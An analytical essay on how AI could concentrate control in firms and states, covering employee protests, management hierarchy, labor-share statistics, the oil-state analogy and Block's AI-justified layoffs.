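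In 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter of protest, but Google went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers.

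Several other factors could explain the difference. After Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organize. Some employees had not heard of the new deal. Rivals had signed similar contracts, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to. The later protest was also much smaller: about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's employees signed. Comparing the two protests can't show how much of the difference is due to AI.

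### If the staff had been replaceable

If AI systems could have done OpenAI's research and engineering in 2023, the board could have accepted 747 resignations. Microsoft would have gained little by hiring the people who left, and Altman, the chief executive, would probably have stayed out. The ability to replace staff would therefore have helped the directors rather than Altman. In general, when employees lose their veto, the people with the formal right to decide gain from it, provided they also control the AI systems. At most companies the board supports the chief executive, so the chief executive would gain.

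The 1981 strike by American air traffic controllers shows what can happen when an employer finds replacements. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of the nearly 13,000 strikers. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept most flights running, and the union collapsed. The strike was illegal, which made the firings easier. Training enough new controllers took years, but an employer that could replace people with AI would not have to wait that long.

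Whether employees were easy to replace would have mattered less in the Maven protest, which relied more on publicity than on resignations. Employees a company doesn't need can still talk to journalists if they know what it is doing. But a company that gives sensitive work to AI agents has to tell fewer people about it.

AI models can also refuse requests, but their owners can retrain them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that the 2026 contract requires Google to remove any safeguards in its models that block something lawful the government wants to do. Google could not make the same promise about an engineer's objections, because the engineer could quit.

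### Why firms have layers

Employees also take part by making decisions themselves. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains why firms divide this work among layers of managers. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to someone who specializes in harder ones. The firm then doesn't have to teach everyone everything, but this uses up managers' time.

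Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, apply this theory to computers. In a simple version, workers can solve a fraction p of their problems, and answering every problem of one worker would take a fraction h of a manager's time. The manager's span of control, or number of direct reports, is then

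span = 1 / (h × (1 − p))

The span of control doesn't show who makes the decisions. If h is 0.5 and workers solve 80 percent of their problems, each manager can supervise ten people. Better information might let workers solve 90 percent, which would raise the span to 20 and leave more decisions to the workers. Faster communication might instead halve h to 0.25. Because getting help then takes less time, the firm might train its workers less, so that they solve only 60 percent of problems. The span would still be ten, but workers would decide much less.

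Bloom and colleagues compare nurses with ambassadors. Easier access to information lets nurses diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace on their own, but they now ask their government because communicating with it is easier.

Data from American and European manufacturers fit the theory. Plant managers had more say over matters such as investment and hiring where they had software that tracked orders, stocks and machine failures. Production workers likewise had more autonomy where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing software. Both groups had less autonomy where there was an intranet, which makes communication easier. Plants closer to Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of the management software began, were more likely to have that software. Bloom and colleagues used each plant's distance from the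 town to test whether the software caused the difference, and the results became stronger.

AI can increase or reduce the number of employees who make decisions. A chatbot that helps a nurse interpret a test result is information technology, and it lets the nurse decide more. A system that summarizes every sales report for head office works more like an intranet, and it lets head office decide more. AI agents do the work themselves, and whoever writes their instructions can set the same rule for thousands of copies. Assistants will probably spread decisions among more employees, while agents will probably concentrate them.

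In the theoretical model of *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a firm with AI never needs more layers of management than it had before. If it removes layers but still directs as many workers, its managers must have more direct reports on average. A firm with 10,000 workers and ten direct reports per manager needs 1,000 supervisors, 100 managers above them, ten above those and a chief executive, or 1,111 managers in total. With 100 direct reports per manager, it needs only 101. An order from the chief executive then passes through one layer of managers instead of three, so far fewer people could object to it on the way.

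*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) adds a limit on how many people one manager can supervise, because some decisions still need a person. If those decisions take at least 2 percent of a manager's time for each direct report, no manager can have more than 50, however good the AI is. The paper assumes such a minimum exists but doesn't measure it, so the limit in practice is unknown.

### Flatter firms

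Large American companies were removing layers of management long before generative AI. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 of them in a 2006 paper, *The Flattening Firm*. Between 1986 and 1998, the average number of managers who reported directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven. The number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter.

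Wulf's later article *The Flattened Firm* (2012) found some evidence in managers' pay that flatter firms gave junior managers more say, as many people had assumed, but stronger evidence that decisions had moved to the top. Many of the chief executives' new direct reports ran central functions such as finance or personnel, and division heads earned less after these people joined the top team. Chief executives said in interviews that they had cut layers to get closer to the business. At the flatter firms, they spent more of their time with their own staff.

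In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) use online résumés to estimate the number of hierarchical layers at 3,128 listed American companies from 2016 to 2023. They rank directors above analysts if analysts at a company often become directors but directors seldom become analysts. They put jobs in the same layer if people move between them in both directions.

The average company had about ten layers, and this average fell over the period. But only 18 percent of companies changed their number of layers, and three-quarters of those changes were increases. The average therefore probably fell because the mix of listed companies changed, not because many companies removed layers. Companies with more layers had higher profits but lower revenue per employee, so cutting managers may raise revenue per employee without making a company more profitable.

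Ewens and Giroud also found that companies tended to lose layers as they advertised more AI jobs. The evidence is weak, because a link this strong would appear by chance up to one time in ten if AI had no effect. The data also end in 2023, before companies could give much work to AI agents.

More recent cuts have come from individual companies, and HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each part of the company to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15 percent, giving bureaucracy rather than AI as the reason. A department with ten non-managers per manager would need about 12 percent fewer managers to do this if its total headcount stayed the same.

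### Are there fewer managers?

Official statistics don't show a general decline in managers. They held 7.2 percent of American jobs in May 2025, up from 7.1 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). An older Bureau series, *Employment by occupation*, put their share at 6.1 percent in 2010 and projected a fall to 5.7 percent by 2020. The two series cover somewhat different groups of workers, so the size of the increase since 2010 is uncertain. But Data USA's *Management occupations* shows that the number of managers grew by about a third between 2014 and 2024, much faster than total employment.

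The Bureau's figures could easily miss a recent fall. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that the May 2025 estimates combine six survey rounds dating back to November 2022, so layoffs in early 2025 would show up only partly. The management category also leaves out most front-line supervisors. For example, the Bureau counts 812,210 supervisors of construction and mining crews as construction workers, although they pass on orders every day and can object to them.

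The number of women in full-time management jobs fell 2.5 percent, from 7.03 million in 2023 to 6.85 million in 2025, according to FRED's official series *Employed full time* (2026). That number had risen 10 percent in 2023 alone, and there may be no similar decline among men.

Spans of control have widened, but only for some managers. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup survey data in which the average manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50 percent more than in 2013. The median stayed at five or six. A few managers with very large teams raise the average without changing the median. For example, if nine managers lead five people each and a tenth manager leads 75, the average is 12 and the median is five. Most of the latest increase came from teams of 25 or more, which 13 percent of managers now lead.

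Managers with larger teams have less time for each person (Fortune, 2026). Harter reports that managers typically spend 40 percent of their time on their own work. In a 40-hour week, that leaves four hours for each member of a team of six, but less than an hour for each member of a team of 25. Employees on the larger team have fewer chances to argue against an order, though their manager is also less likely to notice if they ignore it.

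### Approvals, permissions and strikes

As agents take over more work, a useful indicator would be the share of a firm's consequential actions, such as large payments, dismissals and software releases, that a person approves. No statistical office seems to collect this. In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar measure for its coding tool, Claude Code. New users let the tool act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had partly replaced approving each step with watching the work and stepping in, which an approval rate would not measure.

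An approval rate can also stay at 100 percent while the number of people involved falls. If one person approves 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, each action gets less than 30 seconds. Firms would need to report how many different people approve actions and how often they say no. Firms would also need a common definition of "consequential," or each could choose one that made its figures look good.

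The number of people who can direct a firm's AI agents would be a better indicator of control. Firms should be able to calculate it from their records of who has access to which systems. They would have to separate the people who can give an agent a task from those who can change its standing instructions or shut it down. A company might have 5,000 people in the first group and five in the second. No official survey seems to collect either number. Auditors of listed American companies already check who can change the software behind the accounts, so they could probably check permissions for agents too. A company could still inflate the count by giving permissions to people who never use them.

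Strikes have by far the longest record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted large work stoppages since 1947, and now defines them as those involving at least 1,000 workers. There were 470 in 1952, five in 2009 and 31 in 2024. Researchers at Cornell University and the University of Illinois, who also count smaller stoppages, found 359 in total in 2024. Most of the long decline happened before generative AI, as unions shrank.

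Strike counts also miss most of employees' power to refuse. Neither count includes the OpenAI letter or the Maven petition, because nobody stopped work.

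## Does a falling labor share mean that workers lose control?

Employees who can stop a firm's work can also demand better pay. If they become easier to replace, their pay should eventually suffer, even if nobody goes on strike. Economists can look for this effect in the labor share, the part of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to owners as profit, rent and interest, to governments as taxes on production, and toward replacing worn-out equipment.

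### Two measures that look like one

Harold Meyerson, a columnist for The American Prospect, puts the American labor share at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers received 49.6 percent of income a year later. These are two different statistics, so the difference of more than four points between them doesn't measure how much workers lost in a year.

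Meyerson's figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which divides workers' pay in the nonfarm business sector by the value of that sector's output. The sector excludes government, nonprofits, farms and owner-occupied housing, and accounts for about 76 percent of GDP, according to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). To include the self-employed, the BLS assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees do.

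The 49.6 percent figure is the pay of all employees, including government employees, divided by gross domestic income (GDI), the total income from production in the country. It doesn't count any of the income of the self-employed as pay. The Tax Foundation calculated that employee pay was 50.4 percent of GDI in the second quarter of 2026, while the BLS labor share was 52.8 percent. The difference in definition therefore accounted for 2.4 points, more than half of the apparent fall.

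The table shows each measure over time. The BLS figure for 1960 comes from a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and the one for 2000 comes from *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). The earlier GDI figures are approximate and come from the national accounts.

| Date | BLS labor share, nonfarm business | Employee pay as a share of GDI |
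|---|---|---|
| 1929 | no data | about 49% |
| 1960 | 66.2% (fourth quarter) | about 55.5% |
| 2000 | 63.9% (first quarter) | about 57% |
| 2026, second quarter | 52.8% | 50.4% |

The two measures moved in opposite directions between 1960 and 2000. Many farmers and shopkeepers gave up their businesses and took jobs, which turned their income into employee pay and raised the GDI measure. Main Street Independent reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of income. The 1929 figure is so low partly because far more Americans worked for themselves then, and the measure ignores what they earned.

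Both measures have fallen since 2000, the BLS labor share by 11 points and the GDI measure by six or seven. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that the labor share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Meyerson gives a figure of 70 percent for 1947. That must be a mistake or come from another series, because the BLS labor share on Phillips's chart peaks at 66.2 percent.

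Small quarterly changes in the labor share mean little because the BLS revises its figures. It first put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1 percent and later lowered it to 53.7 percent. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported the 54.1 percent as the lowest on record, so the 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025 must have been revised upward by then.

Inflation explains much of the latest fall. The newsletter writer econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a simple formula:

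growth of labor share = growth of hourly pay − growth of prices − growth of productivity

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in American businesses rose 3.5 percent, the prices of what they produced rose 4.7 percent, and productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The labor share therefore fell by about 3.3 percent, or just under two percentage points. It would have fallen even if productivity had not grown, because pay did not keep up with prices. This hurts workers, but it isn't a sign that firms need fewer of them.

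The labor share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, so the share dropped unless prices fell at least as fast.

### What counts as labor income

*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) reviews the choices statisticians have to make. The table applies five rules to the paper's national accounts figures for 2019.

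| Rule | US labor share in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Employee pay divided by GDP | 53.2% |
| The same, but without taxes on production in GDP | 57.1% |
| Also split the income of the self-employed between labor and capital in the same proportions as other income | 61.9% |
| Instead count all income of the self-employed as labor income | 64.9% |
| Split the income of the self-employed, and subtract depreciation from GDP | 76.3% |

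All five rules are applied to the same workers in the same year, so a labor share of 62 percent in one article and 53 percent in another is not evidence of any change.

Self-employed people's income is hard to divide between labor and capital. An Uber driver, for example, earns money both for driving and for the use of the car, and tax records don't separate the two. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that this income splits between labor and capital in the same way as other businesses' income. The BLS instead assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay for their labor as employees, which makes the fall in the labor share since 1946 look larger, at about 9 percentage points instead of 6.5. The BLS assumption could become more misleading if AI helps people who work alone to earn more. If the average employee earns $50 an hour and a solo consultant with AI tools earns $300, the BLS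 method counts $250 of that as income from capital.

Taxes also encourage some owners to report their pay as profit. A doctor who owns a clinic can often save tax by taking less salary and more profit, especially if the clinic is a "pass-through" business, whose owners pay personal income tax on its profits. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, found that the growth of such businesses accounts for a third of the fall in the corporate labor share, from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 57.9 percent in 2017. Relabeling therefore explains about 1.7 points of the fall. The doctor loses no control when she relabels her pay, because she still owns the clinic.

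Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) explains that when employees receive stock that later rises in value, tax rules tend to treat some of the gain as capital income. The economists Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan call such employees "human capitalists" and estimate that counting their stock as pay would remove much of the fall in the labor share since the 1980s. An engineer at an AI company may earn more from shares than from salary, and the official figures then understate what the company has to pay to keep the people it needs. Those shares may carry few votes, though, as at Anthropic.

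Depreciation can lower the labor share even when owners gain nothing. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, pays workers $60 and spends $10 replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves $30 for owners. Its labor share is 60 percent. If firms then buy AI chips that wear out quickly, output might rise to $105 and replacement costs to $15. The labor share falls to 57 percent, although workers still get $60 and owners still get $30. Karabarbounis prefers to count depreciation as part of output, because replacing equipment uses up real resources and statisticians can only estimate how fast it wears out. But while companies are building data centers this quickly, anyone who wants to know whether owners are gaining at workers' expense should check the labor share both with and without depreciation.

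National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent their homes to themselves, and nearly all of this imaginary rent counts as capital income. When rents rise, the labor share of the whole economy falls, even though many of the owners are workers. Karabarbounis finds that the labor share without housing has fallen by about 4.5 points since 1946, compared with 6.5 points with it. The BLS series already excludes owner-occupied homes.

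None of these corrections makes the fall disappear. All six of Karabarbounis's American measures have declined since World War II, and the labor share fell in 16 of 20 industries between 1987 and 2021. It also fell in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies, all except Brazil, Britain and Russia. Worldwide, it has fallen by about six percentage points since 1980.

### Why the share fell

In the simplest version of Karabarbounis's model, the labor share depends on three things:

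labor share = (1 − α) / (μ × θ)

Here α is the importance of machines and other capital in production, μ is the price of a product divided by the cost of making one more, and θ is the revenue a firm gets from an extra hour of work, divided by the hourly wage. If α is 0.3 and μ and θ are both 1, workers receive 70 percent of income.

The labor share would fall to 64 percent if automation raised α to 0.36, if firms gained power over their customers and μ rose 9 percent, or if firms gained power over their staff and θ rose 9 percent. Any one of these changes could explain most of the fall since 1946. Only the rise in θ would directly reflect weaker bargaining power, and we cannot tell from the labor share alone which change happened.

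In the full model, cheaper or more capable machines lower the labor share if firms can readily use them instead of workers, and raise it if the machines are useful only alongside workers.

Economists have not agreed on why the labor share fell. In the published version of the review, Karabarbounis favors automation and changes in product markets as explanations, according to a summary on Conversable Economist, a blog by an economics journal's managing editor. Those market changes include the growth of superstar firms that spend less of their revenue on wages. Meyerson blames globalization, pressure from investors and the decline of unions, which once represented 35 percent of American private-sector workers and now represent 6 percent. The loss of unions probably did weaken American workers, but, as Conversable Economist points out, it can't explain why the labor share also fell in Italy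 and India.

Another explanation is that firms have become slower to hire and fire. Byunghee Choi and Choongryul Yang attribute 45 percent of the decline in the American labor share between the late 1990s and 2019 to this slowdown, according to the Cato Institute's *Capitalists of the World Aren’t Uniting Against Workers*. They trace the slowdown to the rising cost of employment rules and health insurance. This figure cannot simply be added to the third that Smith and colleagues attribute to pass-through businesses, because the studies cover different years and sectors and their explanations may overlap.

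Most of the decline happened before modern AI. The BLS labor share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, as Phillips's chart shows, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a New York Fed post on Liberty Street Economics, compares the years since the pandemic with earlier recoveries. Before 2000, the labor share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. The recent path looks similar so far, though the late rise has not happened.

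The New York Fed economists also found that the recent decline took place within industries. Workers received less of what their own industry produced, while shifts toward industries that employ few people contributed almost nothing. Automation could cause this pattern, but the declines of the early 2000s and the financial crisis also took place within industries. The post appeared in June 2026, before the BLS published the large second-quarter drop.

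### What pay reveals about bargaining power

The labor share is still some evidence about workers' bargaining position. As econjared notes, it used to rise when unemployment was low, because workers who could easily find another job could push for more pay. Recently it has fallen despite low unemployment. If inflation alone caused the recent fall, pay should eventually catch up with prices. If the labor share kept falling for years while jobs were plentiful, that would be a strong sign that workers had lost bargaining power.

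The labor share measures how much of total income goes to workers, not how many workers receive it. Suppose a company replaces 900 of its 1,000 employees with AI and raises the pay of the other 100 from $60,000 to $600,000, because nobody else can run its systems. It still pays $60 million in wages, so its labor share stays the same if its output does, but it now has 90% fewer employees who could refuse an order.

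Workers can also have a lot of power in industries with a low labor share. By Karabarbounis's figures, workers receive about a third of the value added in American mining and oil, and almost nine-tenths in health care. Yet in late 1978, a strike by roughly 37,000 Iranian oil workers cut the country's output from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. They were around one in a thousand Iranians, and their strike helped bring down the shah a few months later.

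### Do oil states need their people's consent?

Oil states are the best historical test of whether rulers need the consent of fewer people when production needs fewer workers. A government with large oil revenues can pay for an army and a civil service without taxing its citizens much, so it may have less reason to give them a say.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other factors. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

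Ross proposed three ways oil could have this effect and found at least tentative support for each. Governments could use oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, or to pay for repression. Oil could also make a country rich without moving its people into the skilled industrial and office jobs that help workers organize and bargain. The last of these is closest to the worry about AI, because it depends on what people do at work as well as on where the government gets its money.

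*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenged the finding. Comparing oil-rich countries with others can mislead, because many oil-rich countries were autocracies long before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and tested whether they became less democratic as their oil income grew. They found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship, and in some tests higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

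In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the effect of oil had changed in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry and began to collect the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and let the effect differ between periods, they found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after the 1970s but not before.

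This reply is persuasive because it explains why the long-run average could hide a real effect, but it doesn't settle the matter. After the 1970s, democracy spread through Latin America and Eastern Europe for reasons that had little to do with oil. It hardly spread in the Middle East, which had many of the largest oil exporters. The data therefore cannot completely separate the effect of oil from the effects of other differences between these regions.

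Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, more than half a century after it gave all adults the vote, and it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. The state takes most of the profit and invests it in a fund worth about $2 trillion. Parliament decides how much of the fund to spend each year, under a guideline of about 3 percent.

Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't by itself destroy an established democracy. It is much weaker evidence about an economy that no longer needs workers. Most Norwegians of working age have jobs, so they can strike as well as vote, and the government still gets most of its money from sources other than the oil fund.

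Even autocrats with plenty of oil cannot ignore the rest of the population. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, public jobs and other benefits. He needed few Saudis to produce oil, but he needed soldiers and police to obey him and most other people not to revolt. Oil reduces the number of people whose work a ruler needs much more than the number whose obedience he needs.

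### "The Intelligence Curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that once AI can do most work, governments and companies will get their income from AI systems instead of from people, and will have little reason to pay for people's education and health or to protect their political rights. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then more senior ones. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

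The parallel holds best for public finance. Income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of American federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, and most of that came from people's pay. If wages collapsed and the government taxed a few AI companies instead, it would depend on those companies roughly as Saudi Arabia depends on its state oil company. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that the political effect depends on who collects the income, so AI profits might strengthen a ruler if the state took them, or company owners if it didn't.

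AI could weaken citizens more than oil has. An oil ruler still needs people to guard the palace, run the ministries and watch the opposition. If AI systems did this work too, the ruler would no longer need the obedience that King Abdullah spent so much to secure. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and a ruler with machines that reliably followed orders would not face that risk. We can learn very little about this possibility from oil states, because no state has ever been able to govern without human staff.

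The comparison with oil exporters is too pessimistic in other ways. They sell mostly to foreigners, so their citizens can be poor without hurting sales. If AI replaced workers in every country at once, no foreign workers would be left to buy its products, though firms could still sell to the owners of capital, to governments and to each other. Competition between AI companies could also pass much of the benefit on to users through lower prices.

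The biggest difference between oil and AI may be where AI is being developed. Andersen and Ross found that oil made it harder for autocracies to become democracies, not that it turned democracies into autocracies. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are in the United States, which already has elections, courts and many competing sources of wealth. That makes Norway a better comparison than Saudi Arabia, at least at the start. But Norway decided who would own its oil income and who could spend it, and the United States has made no such decisions about income from AI.

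The labor share is also still far above the level that Drago and Laine have in mind. American workers receive about half of all income. The last few percentage points of decline probably don't matter much for political power, but a fall to 20 percent would be a radical change even if the cause were unclear.

### Who decides how to use the rest?

A falling labor share doesn't show who receives the income that workers lose. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long 2026) argues that shareholders have gained less than people think. Between early 2015 and early 2026, total wages and salaries rose 68 percent. Companies' after-tax profits rose 113 percent, but the dividends and interest they paid out rose only 52 percent. Companies kept most of the growth in profits as retained earnings, which rose 168 percent. Governments' income from taxes on production also grew faster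 than wages.

Long is right that the rest of national income doesn't all go to shareholders as cash, but retained earnings still belong to them and usually make their shares more valuable. Shareholders decide how to spend their dividends, whereas directors and executives decide how to spend retained earnings. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the final say. Long's figures are therefore more worrying than reassuring about control, because the money that company leaders control has grown much faster than either wages or dividends.

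The Cato Institute makes a different objection, that many workers own shares and so gain when profits rise. Many do own shares, often through a pension or an index fund, and this can make up for some lost wages. But it gives them little control, because the fund manager normally votes the shares. A worker who loses a job but keeps a retirement account still has a claim on profits, but has lost some power to refuse an order.

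The number of owners can also change without affecting the labor share. Suppose workers receive 30 percent of income in each of two countries. In one, a public fund that answers to an elected parliament owns most of the companies. In the other, a single family owns them. Only the first country's voters can replace the people who control the companies, even though the labor share is the same in both.

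## How much of the change in headcount is caused by AI?

Companies cut staff for many reasons, and the reason affects how far the cuts concentrate control. When AI takes over work that a firm needs, the people who did that work can no longer block the firm's plans by refusing to do it. Dismissing people the firm never needed removes few employees who had that power. Cuts that correct overhiring also stop once the firm is back to its normal size, whereas cuts caused by AI can continue as AI improves.

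### Other reasons to employ fewer people

ChatGPT's effect on headcount is hard to measure because several other changes were discouraging hiring in the same industries when it was released in November 2022.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when people were shopping and working from home. Meta nearly doubled its staff between the end of 2019 and September 2022. It announced 11,000 layoffs on November 9, 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release.

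At the same time, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023. A project that will earn $1 million in ten years is worth about $905,000 today at an interest rate of 1 percent, but only about $614,000 at 5 percent. Higher rates hurt young software companies most, because they pay engineers now for profits they expect much later.

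An American tax change also made engineers more expensive. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research spending, including software development, over five years. A startup that spent its entire $10 million of revenue on programmers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. After the change, it could deduct only $1 million in the first year, so it would have owed 21 percent tax on $9 million, or $1.89 million, despite having already spent all its revenue. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

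Offshoring is easy to mistake for automation because programming and customer support are among the easiest jobs to move abroad and to give to AI. If a company moves 100 programming jobs from California to its own office in India, American employment falls but the company's headcount doesn't. If it outsources the jobs to an Indian contracting firm instead, its headcount falls too.

Venture capital has also gone to fewer kinds of company. AI companies received roughly half of the world's venture funding in 2025, according to Crunchbase, which tracks startups. A startup outside AI that can't raise money won't hire, regardless of how much work AI can do. AI laboratories spend much of the money they raise on computing.

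### Block's 4,000 job cuts

The best-known case of a large employer crediting AI for a deep cut is Block, which owns Square and Cash App. In February 2026 it decided to shrink from about 10,000 employees to 6,000, although its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of what it sells) had risen 17 percent in 2025 to $10.36 billion. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team with AI tools "can do more and do it better," and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

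Critics accused Block of "AI-washing," or blaming AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Block grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,428 by the end of 2022, according to Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor. Some of the new employees came from companies Block bought, such as the lender Afterpay. Block had been trying to shrink for years. It capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023 (The Decoder, *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*), then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Malik also quotes Dorsey telling staff, shortly before Block cut nearly half its workforce, that many of them had been "phoning it in."

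Dorsey admitted that Block had overhired during the pandemic but said it had since corrected this. The finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, defended the cut by citing gross profit per employee in an interview with Estrada (2026), *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and roughly the same while Block was hiring fastest, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Ahuja expected it to reach $2 million in 2026.

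The figures up to 2025 help Block's case. At its 2019 ratio, adjusted for inflation, Block would have had about 16,000 staff in 2025, but it had just over 10,000. By that standard it was already lean. The standard is generous, though, because much of Block's recent growth came from lending, which can expand without a proportional increase in staff.

The jump to $2 million in gross profit per employee is no evidence, because the cut itself raised this ratio by 67 percent, just as it raised revenue per employee. The cut accounts for about three-quarters of the projected doubling, and the 18 percent growth in gross profit that Block forecast accounts for the rest.

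Ahuja also told Estrada that output per engineer had risen 40 percent since September with AI tools. If so, 71 engineers could do what 100 did before, which would justify cutting 29 percent of them. Block cut a larger share than that across the whole company while planning to grow, so it either had people it didn't need or was counting on AI to improve further. Dorsey's message to staff suggests it was counting on AI, since he wrote of acting now rather than cutting gradually "as this shift plays out." That would be typical of such cuts. The Star's *Jack Dorsey’s 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026) cites a Harvard Business Review survey in which executives who cut jobs because of AI had almost always done so before seeing the gains they expected.

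### What has happened at Block since

Block rehired a handful of people in March, including one laid off because of what managers called a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). In a May letter to shareholders, Block (2026) reported that code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5 times since January. Part of that rise, too, comes from having fewer engineers. If Block cut engineers by 40 percent, like the rest of its staff, changes per engineer would have risen 1.7 times with no increase in the total. A rise of 2.5 times would then mean about 50 percent more changes overall. That is still a large increase, but a count of code changes doesn't measure whether they were useful.

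Block's gross profit in the third quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, while spending on product development fell 11 percent. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), which reports these figures, concludes that AI is filling the gap left by the staff. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes a 92 percent rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's loans. But adjusted operating income rose by $443 million, and Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter, so lower payroll could explain about half of the increase. These savings don't show that AI took over the work, because Block would have saved the same amount if nobody did it.

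Gross profit was growing 24 percent a year just before the cut, so Block has kept growing at nearly the same pace with far fewer people. It evidently didn't need all 4,000 of the employees it cut to keep growing in the short run. But Twitter also kept running after Elon Musk dismissed about 80 percent of its staff, and most of those cuts came before AI could do much of the dismissed employees' work. Some of the harm from a cut also takes longer to appear. If Block now checks borrowers less carefully, for example, the losses won't appear until the loans go bad.

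In November Block began cutting jobs again, though Jack Dorsey had justified the February cut partly as a way to avoid repeated rounds. The new cuts were in customer operations, risk operations and a group that handles training and content. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, citing Business Insider, says the notice to staff mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI by name. AI can do routine customer support well, so these cuts are easier to attribute to AI than February's.

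According to Futurism's *Block Bloat*, Block's former head of communications wrote that nobody, "not even Block itself," knows whether AI explains the February headcount cut. That is probably true, because finding out would require comparing Block with an otherwise identical company that did not use AI.

### Comparing exposed firms with others

Researchers can't create a second Block, but they can compare many firms or jobs that AI affects a lot with others that it affects little. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose a researcher follows a group of insurers, which have many tasks that AI can do, and a group of builders, which have few.

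| Invented example | Staff before AI | Staff after | Output before | Output after | Change in staff per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers (more exposed) | 1,000 | 900 | $100 million | $108 million | −17% |
| Builders (less exposed) | 1,000 | 960 | $100 million | $103 million | −7% |

The insurers' 100 lost jobs may not all be due to AI, since the builders also cut 4 percent of their staff, perhaps because of interest rates. If the insurers would have cut the same share without AI, then AI explains 60 of the 100 lost jobs and about 10 percentage points of the 17 percent fall in staff per unit of output.

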